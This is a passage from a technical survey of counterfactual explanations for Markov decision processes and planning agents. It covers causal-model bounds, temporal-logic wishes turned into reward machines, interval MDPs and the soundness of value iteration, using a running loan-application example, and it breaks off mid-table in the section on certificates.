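The answer can therefore also depend on how the modeller names the states. Suppose the model of the two forms has separate end states for each form, such as "granted on the short form" and "granted on the long form". The two actions then have no possible outcome in common, and the Gumbel-max answer rises from 0.6 to 0.8, although nothing about the bank has changed.

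*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* requires the alternative to overlap with the recorded run at least once in every w steps, which keeps it close to the evidence. An algorithm removes all states and actions that would break this rule, and the search for the best k changes then runs on the rest. A smaller w keeps the explanation more specific to the run, but a larger w allows better outcomes.

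In a simulated epidemic, one of ten people was infected and the recorded policy did nothing for seven steps. The best change was to vaccinate the infected person at once, which ended the epidemic. This was possible only with the overlap rule switched off, so the most useful explanation did not depend on the recorded run. The rule also reduced the model from 19,355 states to 210 for w = 7.

In a small grid world, the recorded agent fell into a dangerous state at step 3 of 11. No alternative was better for w up to 6, but from w = 7 the agent could reach the goal. That threshold may be an artefact of the definition, which automatically counts the rule as satisfied when w or fewer steps of the record remain. For w = 7, this applies from step 4, immediately after the fall, so the alternative that reached the goal may have had little connection with the record.

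Overlap does not guarantee that the evidence matters, either. After the loan client quits, the record is certain to stay in Rejected. Resubmitting the form could also lead to Rejected, so the two runs overlap, but we learn nothing about luck from observing an outcome that was certain.

### Bounds over all causal models

Another approach is to compute the whole range of answers instead of choosing one causal model. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, do this by treating each noise value as a complete list of which state follows each state and action. The two forms need only four such lists, but an MDP with ten states and two actions has 10²⁰. Optimising over all of them directly is hopeless, so Lally and colleagues prove a formula. If the recorded step had probability p and the alternative outcome has probability p′ in the MDP,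 its counterfactual probability lies between

max(0, (p′ − (1 − p))/p) and min(1, p′/p).

The two forms have p = 0.5 and p′ = 0.8, which again gives a range of 0.6 to 1. The range is the same if the forms have separate end states, so the bounds do not depend on the names.

Over several steps, such ranges can become too wide to be useful. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions that an analyst can switch off. One is stability. The other, counterfactual monotonicity, requires that the recorded outcome be no less likely than it is in the MDP, and that an outcome that was possible but did not occur be no more likely. The bank could have granted the loan on the short form but did not, so the long form's chance of success cannot exceed 0.8, and the range shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.8. The range stays wider than the single value 0.6 because Lally and colleagues apply stability only to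 the outcome that occurred, whereas getting exactly 0.6 also requires stability for clients whose short form succeeds.

The Gumbel-max model can violate monotonicity. In one example, the recorded step could have led to states 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it led to state 1. The alternative leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Nothing in the record favours either state, but the Gumbel-max model shifts the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Under monotonicity, they stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

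Lally and colleagues use the bounds to compute a policy that maximises the expected reward in the worst case. Its worst case was better than the Gumbel-max policy's in all five simulated environments they tested. This was guaranteed, because the method maximises exactly this quantity, so the size of the difference is more informative. The worst-case expected reward was 346 against 304 in a fairly predictable grid world, but 1,660 against −85 in a simulation of sepsis treatment. The Gumbel-max policy can still do better on average over the possible causal models, as it did for one sepsis patient who had died.

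The robust policy often repeats the recorded actions when it cannot guarantee an improvement. In those cases, the explanation is that no change would reliably have helped.

One can learn much less about a single run when the environment is more random. In the predictable grid world, the bounds on a transition probability were 0.08 wide on average. In a more random version, they were 0.55 wide, even with both assumptions. Computing the bounds was 4 to 250 times as fast as using the Gumbel-max model.

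### When the probabilities are estimates

These bounds still assume that the MDP's probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, from October 2026, replaces each probability with a confidence interval computed from recorded runs. The new bounds hold for every MDP within the intervals and every causal model that fits it, under the same two assumptions. If the intervals contain the true MDP with 90 per cent confidence, the bounds contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90 per cent confidence.

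Suppose that several hundred applications of each kind show that the short form succeeds with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and the long form with a probability between 0.75 and 0.85. The lower bound for this client is then (0.75 − 0.55)/0.45 = 0.44, using the highest probability for the short form and the lowest for the long one. The upper bound is 0.85, so the range widens from 0.6–0.8 to 0.44–0.85.

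More data cannot remove the part of the range that comes from not knowing the causal model. The following average bounds show this for an improved policy in the predictable grid world, whose true expected reward was 333.

| Basis of the model | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 | 148 |
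| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

A hundred times as much data narrows the range by less than a third, and even perfect knowledge of the probabilities leaves 138.

The method then looks for the smallest number of changed actions that guarantees a required expected reward in the worst case. In one run, a grid-world agent walked into a fire. Changing one action avoided the fire in most alternative runs, but none of these reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60 per cent reached it. What the agent should have done differently therefore depends on whether the aim is to avoid the failure or to succeed.

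The Gumbel-max model often led to fewer changes, because the changes had to work under only one causal model. The robust answer may instead include more changes than the goal requires, because some of its lower bounds are looser than necessary.

### A logic for questions about a run

Formulas such as P≤0.2 (eventually Rejected) refer to a model and a policy but not to a record. Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti's 2025 paper introduces a temporal logic, PCFTL, that adds the record. Its main operator is

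I@t.P≤p (φ).

The formula is true if φ would have had a probability of at most p had the change I taken effect t steps before the end of the record, with the same underlying randomness. The change I is usually a switch to another policy. If t is 0, the formula is a forecast from the present state, and if there is also no change of policy, it is an ordinary probabilistic formula.

For the loan client who quit, the record is Start, Application, Rework, Rejected. Let I be the policy "always resubmit". The formula I@1.P≤0.2 (eventually Rejected) goes back one step, to Rework, and is true because the probability of rejection is exactly 0.2. The calculation continues past the end of the record, using the MDP's ordinary probabilities. This matters for safety because two policies may both avoid a collision during the recorded period, but one may leave the robot in a more dangerous position than the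 other.

The logic relies on the Gumbel-max model, and an example from the paper shows how much its answers depend on that model. Pressing a light switch changes the light with probability 0.9, and leaving it alone keeps the light as it is with probability 0.9. The light was on, nobody touched the switch, and the light went off. Kazemi and colleagues compute a probability of 1 that the light would also have gone off if someone had pressed the switch.

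But suppose a fault reverses the switch one time in ten, so that pressing it does nothing and leaving it alone changes the light. This mechanism matches all the probabilities in the MDP. Because the light went off untouched, the fault must have been active, and the probability that pressing the switch would have turned the light off is 0. Without further assumptions, the formula by Lally and colleagues gives the full range from 0 to 1, so the certainty comes entirely from assuming stability.

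Kazemi and colleagues show that a program can in principle decide any PCFTL formula, but their implementation samples runs and performs a statistical test. The user sets the acceptable probability of a wrong answer, and the implementation samples until it can decide. It handles only formulas that have a time limit and no nested counterfactuals. It checks an alternative policy that the user supplies and does not search for one.

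They tested it in four grid-world tasks with two neural networks per task, one trained for 10 million steps and the other for only 200. The formula required success with a probability of at least 0.9. Only the well-trained networks met this requirement, and they did so every time. No test needed more than 125 samples, but the tests were easy because the two networks differed so much. The number of samples needed rises as the true probability approaches 0.9, and estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence can take more than 18,000 samples.

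### When to ask about a single run

Someone choosing their next action needs the forecast. The client with the two forms should expect the long one to succeed with probability 0.8, because the bank's next decision involves new luck. The range from 0.6 to 1 applies only to the application that failed.

Judgments of responsibility depend on that range. Oberst and Sontag give the example of medical malpractice, where a claimant must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach of proper care. A court asking whether the long form would more likely than not have succeeded could answer yes, since even the lowest value is above one half. If the range included one half, the answer would depend on an untestable assumption, and reporting only the single number from the Gumbel-max model would hide this.

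Individual runs are also useful for finding errors in a model. Oberst and Sontag trained a sepsis policy on 1,000 simulated patients, with blood sugar and diabetes missing from the data. Standard estimates rated this policy above the one that had treated the patients, although it was much worse. The average over counterfactual runs was just as wrong. But Oberst and Sontag also used the runs to pick out the patients, 10 per cent of the total, who had died but who, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the full record showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. A doctor reading that patient's chart could have noticed the mistake.

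A recorded outcome can also help with future decisions if its cause persists. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) tested this with simulated vehicles, such as a boat in an unknown current. The task was to find, in hindsight, the command that would have reached a goal. A learned model that used the observed outcome succeeded in 35 to 69 per cent of events, depending on the task. A planner that had the exact simulator but not the outcome succeeded in 14 to 23 per cent.

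Over three consecutive steps, using the outcome raised success from 4–25 per cent to 11–51 per cent when the same disturbance lasted the whole episode. When each step had a new disturbance, using the outcome changed success by −4 to +6 percentage points.

The MDP methods draw new noise at every step, so the noise cannot represent a cause that lasts for several steps. If the bank refused the short form because of the client's debts, those debts will also count against the next application. They therefore belong in the state, where they can affect both the forecast and the counterfactual.

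## Asking for a different way of behaving or a different task

Some questions concern how an agent reaches its goal. Someone who watches a robot walk past a treasure on its way to the exit may ask, "Why did it not collect the treasure first?" The robot did not fail, so there is no probability of failure to reduce. One way to answer is to find how the robot would behave if it had to collect the treasure but otherwise followed its policy as closely as possible.

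*Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries* (Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières, 2026) automates this. The method needs the agent's policy for every state, but not the reward that produced it. The user writes one or more wishes in temporal logic, a program turns each wish into a reward, and a learning algorithm searches for policies that balance the wishes against the original behaviour.

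### From a wish to a reward

The wishes are formulas of linear temporal logic on finite traces, a logic without probabilities. A trace lists which facts hold at each step of a run. Examples of wishes are "eventually treasure", "always safe" and "whenever not safe, safe at the next step", where "safe" means not next to a cliff.

Lequen and colleagues allow two types of formula, because the algorithm has to hand out rewards while the run is still going on:

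- A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it reaches a point after which nothing can undo this. "Eventually treasure" is co-safe.
- A formula is safe if every run that violates it reaches a point after which nothing can repair this. "Always safe" is a safe formula.

No finite run can show whether the waiter satisfies "Whenever a table is dirty, the waiter eventually clears it". The waiter can still clear a dirty table later, and even if every table is clear now, one may become dirty and stay dirty. Lequen and colleagues suggest replacing "eventually" with a deadline, such as "within five steps".

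The program first translates the formula into a finite automaton, which reads the run step by step and keeps track only of what still matters for the wish. Adding rewards to the automaton's transitions gives a reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a robot that delivers coffee. The machine starts in a state for "no coffee yet", switches to a second state when the robot picks up the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot then reaches the office. Reaching the office without coffee earns nothing, so the reward depends on the past. Adding the machine's state to the environment's state removes this dependence, and ordinary reinforcement learning works on the combined state. The machine's memory is finite, so it cannot count visits to a place without limit.

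For a co-safe wish, Lequen and colleagues pay +1 when the automaton enters the state "satisfied". For a safe wish, they pay −1 when it enters the state "broken". All other transitions pay 0. This is their machine for an agent that should not stay next to a cliff for two steps in a row:

| Machine state | Next cell is safe | Next cell is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0: last cell was safe | Stay in 0 | Go to 1 |
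| 1: last cell was unsafe | Return to 0 | Go to 2, reward −1 |
| 2: broken | Stay in 2 | Stay in 2 |

After the first violation, additional violations carry no further penalty. A user who wants the agent to be safe as often as possible, even after a violation, needs a different machine.

Many users cannot write such formulas. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that lets users make requests in ordinary language. A language model can convert "more conservative" into a numerical adjustment of the agent's actions, or write code for an alternative policy, such as a controller that only switches between on and off. Temporal logic has no term for "conservative", but a program can check whether a run satisfies a formula without having to interpret what the user meant.

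### Staying close to the original policy

A second kind of reward machine measures agreement with the original policy. It has a single state and pays +1 for each step at which the agent does what the original policy would have done, and −5 for each step at which it does something else. Before discounting, a run of n steps with k deviations therefore earns

(n − k) − 5k = n − 6k.

This score counts deviating steps, whereas Lequen and colleagues' formal definition uses d₀, the number of states in which two policies differ. The score also rises with the length of the run, so a shortcut lowers the score even if it needs few deviations.

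The formal definition is also stricter than the experiments because it requires the wish to hold from every possible starting state. No policy can make "always safe" true for an agent that starts next to a cliff. The experiments only consider runs from the usual start.

Lequen and colleagues look for the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Training a single policy on a weighted sum of the rewards would require users to know in advance how much each wish is worth to them, and they rarely do. The algorithm is a variant of Pareto Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning estimates one number for each action in each state, whereas Pareto Q-learning keeps a set of vectors, with one entry per objective, and discards the dominated ones. A single training run therefore yields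 several policies. The number of possible combinations of satisfied and unsatisfied wishes doubles with each added wish, from four with two wishes to 1,024 with ten.

The explanation lists the steps at which a new policy differs from the original. This requires the original policy to cover the whole environment, because after a detour to the treasure, the agent continues from cells that the original run never visited. A single recorded plan would not include actions for those cells.

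### Treasure, cliffs and dirty tables

In the first experiments, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the bottom right, and falling off a cliff ends the run. The original policy takes the shortest path. The four maps have between 54 and 130 states, and no training run took more than two minutes.

| Map | Wishes | Policies found besides the original |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure away from the shortest path | Eventually treasure | One that collects it |
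| Shortest path along the cliffs, treasure elsewhere | Eventually treasure; always safe | One for each wish, one for both |
| Treasure next to a cliff | Eventually treasure; always safe | One for each wish |
| Cliffs in the middle | At some point, approach a cliff and step away at once; whenever unsafe, be safe at the next step | One for the first wish only, one for both |

On the third map, the wishes conflict. The original policy earns 0 for the treasure and −1 for safety, the treasure policy earns 1 and −1, and the safe policy earns 0 and 0. The map is small enough that it is obvious no policy can earn 1 and 0, so the user learns that getting the treasure means giving up safety. In a thesis on planning, Eifler gives answers of the same form, "To satisfy Q you have to forgo A", by computing the smallest sets of goals that no plan can achieve together. That computation shows that the goals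 conflict, whereas a learning algorithm that finds no policy that satisfies both wishes may have missed one.

The second wish on the last map has a loophole, because an agent that never goes near a cliff satisfies it without ever stepping away from one. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) proposes a test for such cases. In its example, an agent has to reach a goal, avoid holes and, whenever it visits a cell called "act", later visit one called "reset". One successful path visits both cells and another avoids "act" altogether. The test for whether the reset clause mattered is whether the path would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible. The path that avoids "act" would, so the clause played no part in it. On Lequen and colleagues' map, the first wish closes the loophole because it requires the agent to approach a cliff.

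Their other environment is a restaurant with 576 states. A waiter fetches food from the kitchen for two tables. Each table becomes dirty five steps after it is served, and the waiter then has to clear it and throw the leftovers away. The original policy serves the right table, then the left, and waits until both are dirty before it starts clearing. This takes 27 steps.

The user wishes that the two tables are never dirty at the same time. Besides the original policy, the algorithm returned one that clears the right table before serving the left one and finishes two steps sooner. The rewards don't favour speed. The new policy is faster because it fills the waiting time with useful work, which exposes a weakness of the original. The formula alone would also accept a waiter who never serves the second table, so the reward for agreement is needed to keep the waiter working. The algorithm also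 found a suitable policy for a second wish, that the waiter serves the left table while the right one is still waiting. Each search took ten seconds or less.

The restaurant's states omit the time since a table was served, which determines when the table becomes dirty. Nine positions, two yes-or-no flags for what the waiter carries and four conditions for each of the two tables account for all 576 states (9 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4). The environment as described is therefore not a proper MDP, although the learned policies may depend on the past, which can make up for the missing information.

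Lequen and colleagues also report that their method converged faster than ordinary Q-learning trained from scratch, and that Q-learning failed to learn the restaurant wishes in reasonable time. With rewards for both wishes on the third map, Q-learning oscillated between them before settling on one. The speed comparison is rough because they tracked the quality of a set of policies for their method but the reward of a single policy for Q-learning.

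### Wishes when chance plays a part

Because the environments are deterministic, following a returned policy's single run from the start is enough to check that the wish holds. This check does not show that the policy deviates as little as possible, because the search is a learning process that may stop before reaching the true Pareto front.

The method does not apply to the loan client, because both the bank's decisions and the client's choices are partly random. Reward machines themselves, as Toro Icarte and colleagues define them, do allow for chance. If the probabilities are known, one can combine the MDP with the automaton for a safe wish and limit the probability of reaching "broken", as the loan client limits the probability of reaching Rejected. The optimisation problem for counterfactual strategies then applies to the combined model.

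The loan model already has separate states for applications with and without advice, so it needs no automaton for the wish "take advice before applying". Suppose the impatient client always wants to do this and also to keep the probability of rejection at or below 0.2. They then have to start with a consultation every time. If they quit after it with probability q, the requirement is

q + (1 − q) × 0.076 ≤ 0.2,

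so q can be at most 0.134, instead of 1 as before. With equal weights, this policy is at a distance of 3.207 from the client's habits, compared with 1.617 for the closest policy without the wish. The difference is the price of insisting on advice.

### Whether the agents could do it at all

A user may want to know only whether the present policy ever does what they have in mind. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, answer such questions for teams of agents. In their main example, three robots have to put out a fire, remove an obstacle and rescue a victim. The user asks why the robots don't complete certain tasks in a certain order, and the method works as follows:

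1. Run the trained policy many times and build a small model from the samples. Its states record only which tasks each robot has completed, and its probabilities come from counting.
2. Translate the question into a formula of the form P>0 (eventually task 1, and after that eventually task 2, and so on). Tasks that the user does not mention may happen at any time.
3. Let the model checker PRISM search the model for such a run. If there is one, the answer is yes.
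4. Otherwise, collect more samples, starting from situations that already match the first part of the request and that have few samples so far. Then check again.
5. If the answer is still no, find the first task that fails. Compare the states in which the robots have just completed it with all the others, and reduce the difference to the shortest logical formula.
6. Turn the formula into a sentence, correct the request accordingly and repeat until the request is feasible.

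Suppose the user asks for robots I and II to remove the obstacle, then for robot I to rescue the victim, and then for robots II and III to put out the fire. The program reports that the robots must put out the fire before they remove the obstacle. It moves that task to the front, checks again and finds that robot I needs robot III's help with the victim. Once robot III is added to the rescue, the request is feasible.

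Boggess and colleagues tested the method on twelve tasks with up to nine agents. The models had between 28 and 1,089 states. Feasible requests took 0.8 to 24 seconds, and infeasible ones took 2 to 127 seconds.

The model checker searches the whole model, but the model contains only sampled behavior. A "no" therefore holds only with high probability, as Boggess and colleagues acknowledge. They consider a "yes" certain because every transition in the model comes from a real decision, but a path through the model can combine decisions from different runs. Suppose that in one run the robots put out the fire, remove the obstacle and stop, and that in another they remove the obstacle, put out the fire and rescue the victim. If the same robots do each task in both runs, both pass through the same model state, with the fire out and the obstacle gone. The model then contains the order fire, obstacle,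 victim, which the robots may never follow. Replaying the policy until the requested order occurs would confirm the "yes".

The formula P>0 also counts an order as feasible even if it happens once in a million runs. The reasons describe regularities in the samples, so "the fire must come first" may be a law of the environment or just a pattern in this particular policy's behavior.

In the original setting, one joint policy controls all agents. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) extends the approach to agents that each follow their own policy and see only part of the situation. The order of two tasks by different agents is then sometimes unknown, so the explanation is worded to show that a task "may" have to come first.

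### Asking a planner for its reasons

If the agent's real objectives are known, an explanation can refer to them. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, study agents that plan with a list of temporal-logic rules, some of which take priority over others. A user can ask "Why ψ?" for any safe or co-safe formula ψ about the agent's behaviour. There are three possible answers:

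- ψ is not true of what the agent did. The program returns the smallest set of facts about the run that proves this.
- No possible run would have made ψ false.
- Some run would have made ψ false. The program makes "not ψ" the most important rule, plans again and reports which of the agent's own rules the new plan breaks.

In their example, a shopping robot should leave the shop with as many items as possible, but the ban on shoplifting takes priority. It has enough money for either a pair of glasses or a watch, and buys the glasses. When a user asks why it did not leave with everything, it replies that this would have violated more important rules.

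When asked for details, the agent describes a plan in which it buys the watch and steals the glasses. It had actually bought the glasses, so a plan that kept that purchase and stole the watch would have changed less while breaking the rules to the same degree. The planner looks for the alternative that best satisfies the rules and ignores how far it is from the original behaviour, so its plans can include pointless changes. One remedy is to break ties by choosing the alternative closest to the original behaviour.

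Kasenberg and colleagues find the alternative by planning on a combination of the environment and the rules' automata, without a separate model checker. The explanations require a deterministic environment, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of rules. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues similarly compare a plan with the one produced after adding the user's suggestion to the planning model as a restriction.

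Kasenberg and colleagues can justify a decision because they know what the agent is trying to achieve. Lequen and colleagues do not know the original reward. Their policies show how much the agent would have to deviate from its original behaviour to meet a request, but not why training led to that behaviour.

### Changing the task

If no plan fulfils a wish, the obstacle may be the task itself. Gigante and colleagues' counterfactual scenarios change the task as little as possible and keep the planning method the same. A planning problem here consists of facts that are true or false, actions with preconditions and effects, an initial state and a goal. The wish is again a formula of temporal logic on finite traces. An existential scenario is a closest task in which at least one plan fulfils the wish. A universal scenario is a closest task that has at least one plan and in which every plan fulfils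 the wish.

In their delivery example, the user may want the truck to visit the coffee shop before the butchery, but no road leads from the coffee shop to the butchery. An existential scenario relaxes the precondition for driving so that the truck can make this trip. If the user wants the truck to return to the depot after completing all deliveries, whichever plan the planner picks, a universal scenario adds "truck at the depot" to the goal.

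Gigante and colleagues analyse three kinds of change:

| What changes | What counts as one edit | Finding an existential scenario | Finding a universal scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Switching one fact | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Goal | Adding or removing one goal state | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Preconditions | Adding or removing one state in which an action is possible | PSPACE-complete | At most nondeterministic exponential time with an NP oracle |

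PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Finding an ordinary plan is PSPACE-complete, so five of the six tasks are no harder in this sense. For the sixth, there is only an upper bound on its difficulty.

The result concerns worst-case memory use and gives little indication of running times. To change the initial state, Gigante and colleagues' procedure tries every state within the permitted number of edits. With 100 facts and up to three edits, there are 166,751 such states, and each requires solving a problem as hard as planning. Gigante and colleagues have not yet implemented the method. Practical work on related explanations has begun, for example in *Explainable Planning via Counterfactual Task Analysis for the Beluga Challenge and Beyond* (Gestrin, Söderholm and colleagues, 2025).

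The smallest edit is often not a sensible one. Moving the driver from the coffee shop to the depot takes two edits, one to remove the old location and one to add the new one. The second edit alone also solves the problem, but it puts the driver in two places at once. If any sequence of actions fulfils the wish, one edit to the goal is always enough for an existential scenario, because the sequence's final state can be declared a goal. Gigante and colleagues therefore let users add plausibility constraints to the formula, which does not put the problem in a harder complexity class. They also leave the effects of actions unchanged, because otherwise the first action could be edited to achieve the whole goal.

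The number of edits can also differ greatly from what a person would consider a small change. If a goal leaves ten facts open, it covers 1,024 states. Requiring one of them to be true adds a single condition but removes 512 of those states.

Their theory covers only planning without chance, but both types of scenario make sense for the loan. To keep the probability of rejection at or below 0.2 whatever the client does, the bank would have to remove the option to quit after a consultation and at Rework. The worst client would then apply alone and quit after a mistake, with a rejection probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.145. A bank cannot stop people from walking away, so a plausibility constraint would have to exclude this change. The bank could, however, complete the rework for the client.

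## What the guarantees cover and where they stop

A counterfactual strategy can have up to three guarantees: the change works, no smaller change works, and the agent needs only actions it controls. If the solver reports that the problem is infeasible, the guarantee is instead that no change works. All of these guarantees are about a model, and one can fail while the others hold.

A model checker verifies that **the change works** on the Markov chain that the new policy induces. Gross et al. (2026) point out in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* that the behaviour of this chain depends only on the transition probabilities and the policy. The guarantee therefore lapses when either changes, for example when a bank becomes stricter or a developer retrains the network.

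The solver proves that no valid policy is closer to the original than the one it recommends, but this proof depends on an accurate record of the original policy. Suppose the record shows that the impatient loan client always quits after a consultation, when in fact they would always apply. The client could then quit at Rework with probability 0.170 and still meet the limit of 0.2. The recommended probability of 0.1447 would also meet the limit, but it would no longer be the smallest change.

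If the method proves that no change works, the proof also covers policies with memory, because memory cannot lower the smallest achievable probability of rejection. The proof does not hold if the modeller left out an action that the client could take. A timeout does not prove that a change is possible or impossible.

**Only permitted actions.** This guarantee comes from the modeller, because an algorithm cannot detect that one of the available actions belongs to the bank.

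The table compares the other three guarantees for the main methods.

| Method | Does the change work? | Is it the smallest? | Can it prove that no change works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver, finished | Proved | Proved | Yes |
| Exact solver, out of time | Proved if it found a policy | Unknown | No |
| Best achievable probability, from a model checker | Proved for the best policy | No | Yes |
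| Best k changes in one recorded run | On average, under one causal model | Yes, if one raises k step by step | Yes, under the same causal model |
| Robust changes in one recorded run | With a stated confidence, under two causal assumptions | Sometimes larger than necessary | No |
| Language-model proposals, checked by Storm | Proved by the final check | No | No |
| COUNTERPOL | Estimated from episodes | Only encouraged | No |
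| RACCER | Estimated from ten replays | Best that a limited search found | No |
| Learned policies for temporal-logic wishes | Checked by a run, if nothing is random | Unknown, since learning may stop early | No |

### A minimal change has no margin

The closest policy that meets a limit usually only just meets it, because a larger change would increase the distance from the original policy. In that case, the guarantee fails if the real outcome is even slightly worse than the model predicts.

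In the loan model, the bank sends half of all direct applications to Rework. If the true share is 0.55, the probability of rejection under the minimal counterfactual strategy is

0.95 × 0.55 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1447) + 0.05 = 0.215.

To get back to 0.2, the client has to lower the probability of quitting at Rework from 0.1447 to 0.109. "Always resubmit" is much less fragile. It gives a probability of rejection of 0.155 with the stricter bank, and it stays within the limit until the bank sends back 79 per cent of direct applications. Its distance from the client's habits is 1.778 instead of 1.617, so a small additional change gives a large margin.

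### Interval MDPs and robust synthesis

An analyst can build in such a margin systematically with an interval MDP, which gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. It represents all the MDPs whose probabilities lie within these bounds. A robust policy meets the requirement in all of them.

Robust value iteration computes the worst case. For each action, it shifts as much probability as the bounds allow towards the worst next states, then updates the values as usual. According to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026), PRISM and Storm implement this method. The paper also uses interval MDPs as finite approximations of systems with continuous states.

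The price of robustness for the loan client depends on how many of the numbers are uncertain:

| Uncertain probabilities | Highest permitted probability of quitting at Rework | Change at Rework |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.145 | 0.555 |
| Sent to Rework: 0.45–0.55 | 0.109 | 0.591 |
| Also, refusal after rework: 0.15–0.25 | 0.049 | 0.651 |
| Also, mistake in the form: 0.03–0.07 | 0.006 | 0.694 |
| As above, but mistake: 0.02–0.08 | None is low enough | – |

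In the last row, even a client who always resubmits has a worst-case rejection probability of 0.2065, so the client has to change a second habit, for example by also applying after every consultation. A slightly wider interval can therefore increase the number of changes in an explanation from one to two.

When probabilities are given as intervals, a report that "no robust policy exists" does not prove that the agent could not have succeeded. Suppose the bank sends between 5 and 15 per cent of applications with advice to Rework, and refuses between 15 and 25 per cent of reworked ones. The best policy then has a probability of rejection between 0.0075 and 0.0375. A limit of 0.03 on that probability cannot be guaranteed, but it may be achievable. Only a limit below 0.0075 is impossible to meet in every model within the bounds.

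An explanation can also allow several actions in a state instead of prescribing exact probabilities. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, compute the largest set of permitted choices that still guarantees that the requirement is met for all transition probabilities within the bounds. Their method handled models with hundreds of thousands of states.

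In the original loan model, the client has eight options in four states, and at most six can remain if every way of choosing among them must meet the limit of 0.2. One solution forbids quitting at Rework and quitting after a consultation. Another forbids quitting at Rework and starting with a consultation. Both guarantee that the probability of rejection is at most 0.145, but the impatient client already follows the second solution in every state except Rework. Both solutions permit six options, so the number of options doesn't show which is closer to the client's habits, and the most permissive advice need not be the closest.

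### How much data an interval needs

Analysts often compute the bounds with the Clopper–Pearson method, which derives a confidence interval from the number of times each outcome occurred. All the intervals must be right at the same time, so the analyst must divide the permitted risk of error among them. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) divides this risk equally among all combinations of a state, an action and a next state.

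For the loan, an interval of 0.45 to 0.55 for the bank's first decision requires about 400 direct applications at 95 per cent confidence, if nothing else is uncertain. The model has 9 states and 5 actions, which makes 405 combinations of state, action and next state. Dividing the 5 per cent risk of error among all of them raises the number of applications to about 1,500. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* divides the risk only among the transitions that involve chance. The loan model has eight of these, so this method requires about 770 applications.

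If the intervals contain the true model with a given confidence, then with at least that confidence, a robust policy performs at least as well in reality as computed. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) proves this for models whose states consist of several variables. The result assumes that the true system is an MDP with the chosen states. If those states omit a variable needed for this assumption to hold, collecting more data does not restore the guarantee.

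Data alone also cannot show that something never happens. If an outcome did not occur in 1,000 attempts, the 95 per cent interval for its probability still extends to about 0.0037. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this problem remains at any sample size, and that a common workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. *Robust Counterfactuals* assumes that the analyst knows which transitions are possible, and in most of its environments gives each one a probability of at least 0.01. If a possible failure has a probability of 0.001, that minimum would exclude the true model.

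In the experiments on single recorded runs, using an estimated model instead of the exact one often lowered the worst-case reward only slightly. With 100,000 runs of data, policies computed from the estimated model of the game Frozen Lake had a worst-case reward of 34.6 on the exact model, compared with 34.7 for policies computed from the exact model. The gap was larger in an aircraft simulation with more states, where the figures were −24.6 and −11.1. Larger models need wider intervals for the same overall confidence, so the explanation may include more changes than necessary.

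### Stopping too early

Even with a perfect model, the computed probability can be wrong. Ordinary value iteration starts with a probability of 1 for the target and 0 for all other states, then applies the Bellman equations repeatedly until the values barely change. It can stop too early, because a value that changes slowly may still be far from the true probability.

This problem does not arise in the loan model, which has no loops. It can arise in a model that advances minute by minute and loops while the client waits. Suppose that in each minute the bank rejects a waiting application with probability 0.0000408, grants it with probability 0.0001592, and otherwise leaves the client waiting. The true probability of eventual rejection is 0.0000408/0.0002 = 0.204.

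With a tolerance of 0.000001, value iteration stops after about 18,500 rounds and returns 0.199. The program would wrongly report that the policy meets the limit of 0.2. The error of 0.005 can be 5,000 times the tolerance because the tolerance limits only the change in the last round.

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that popular model checkers used value iteration without a sound stopping rule until about a decade earlier. Interval iteration fixes this by running a second calculation that approaches the true value from above. In the example, the upper value is still about 0.224 when the lower one reaches 0.199, so the program continues. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents another variant that safely approximates these probabilities.

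A sound algorithm can still have a faulty implementation. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) mentions that the model checker mcsta failed to converge on some inputs when using interval iteration for expected rewards. It also provides an implementation for reachability probabilities with a machine-checked proof of correctness that covers floating-point rounding.

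### Certificates

Another remedy is to check each result instead of the program that produced it. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) defines certificates for this purpose, which are lists of numbers that a much simpler program can check. The next table contains two certificates for the loan model. The first proves that a client who quits at Rework with probability 0.14 meets the limit of 0.2. The second proves that no policy can achieve 0.01.

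| State | Upper bound under the new policy | Lower bound for every policy | Steps to Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
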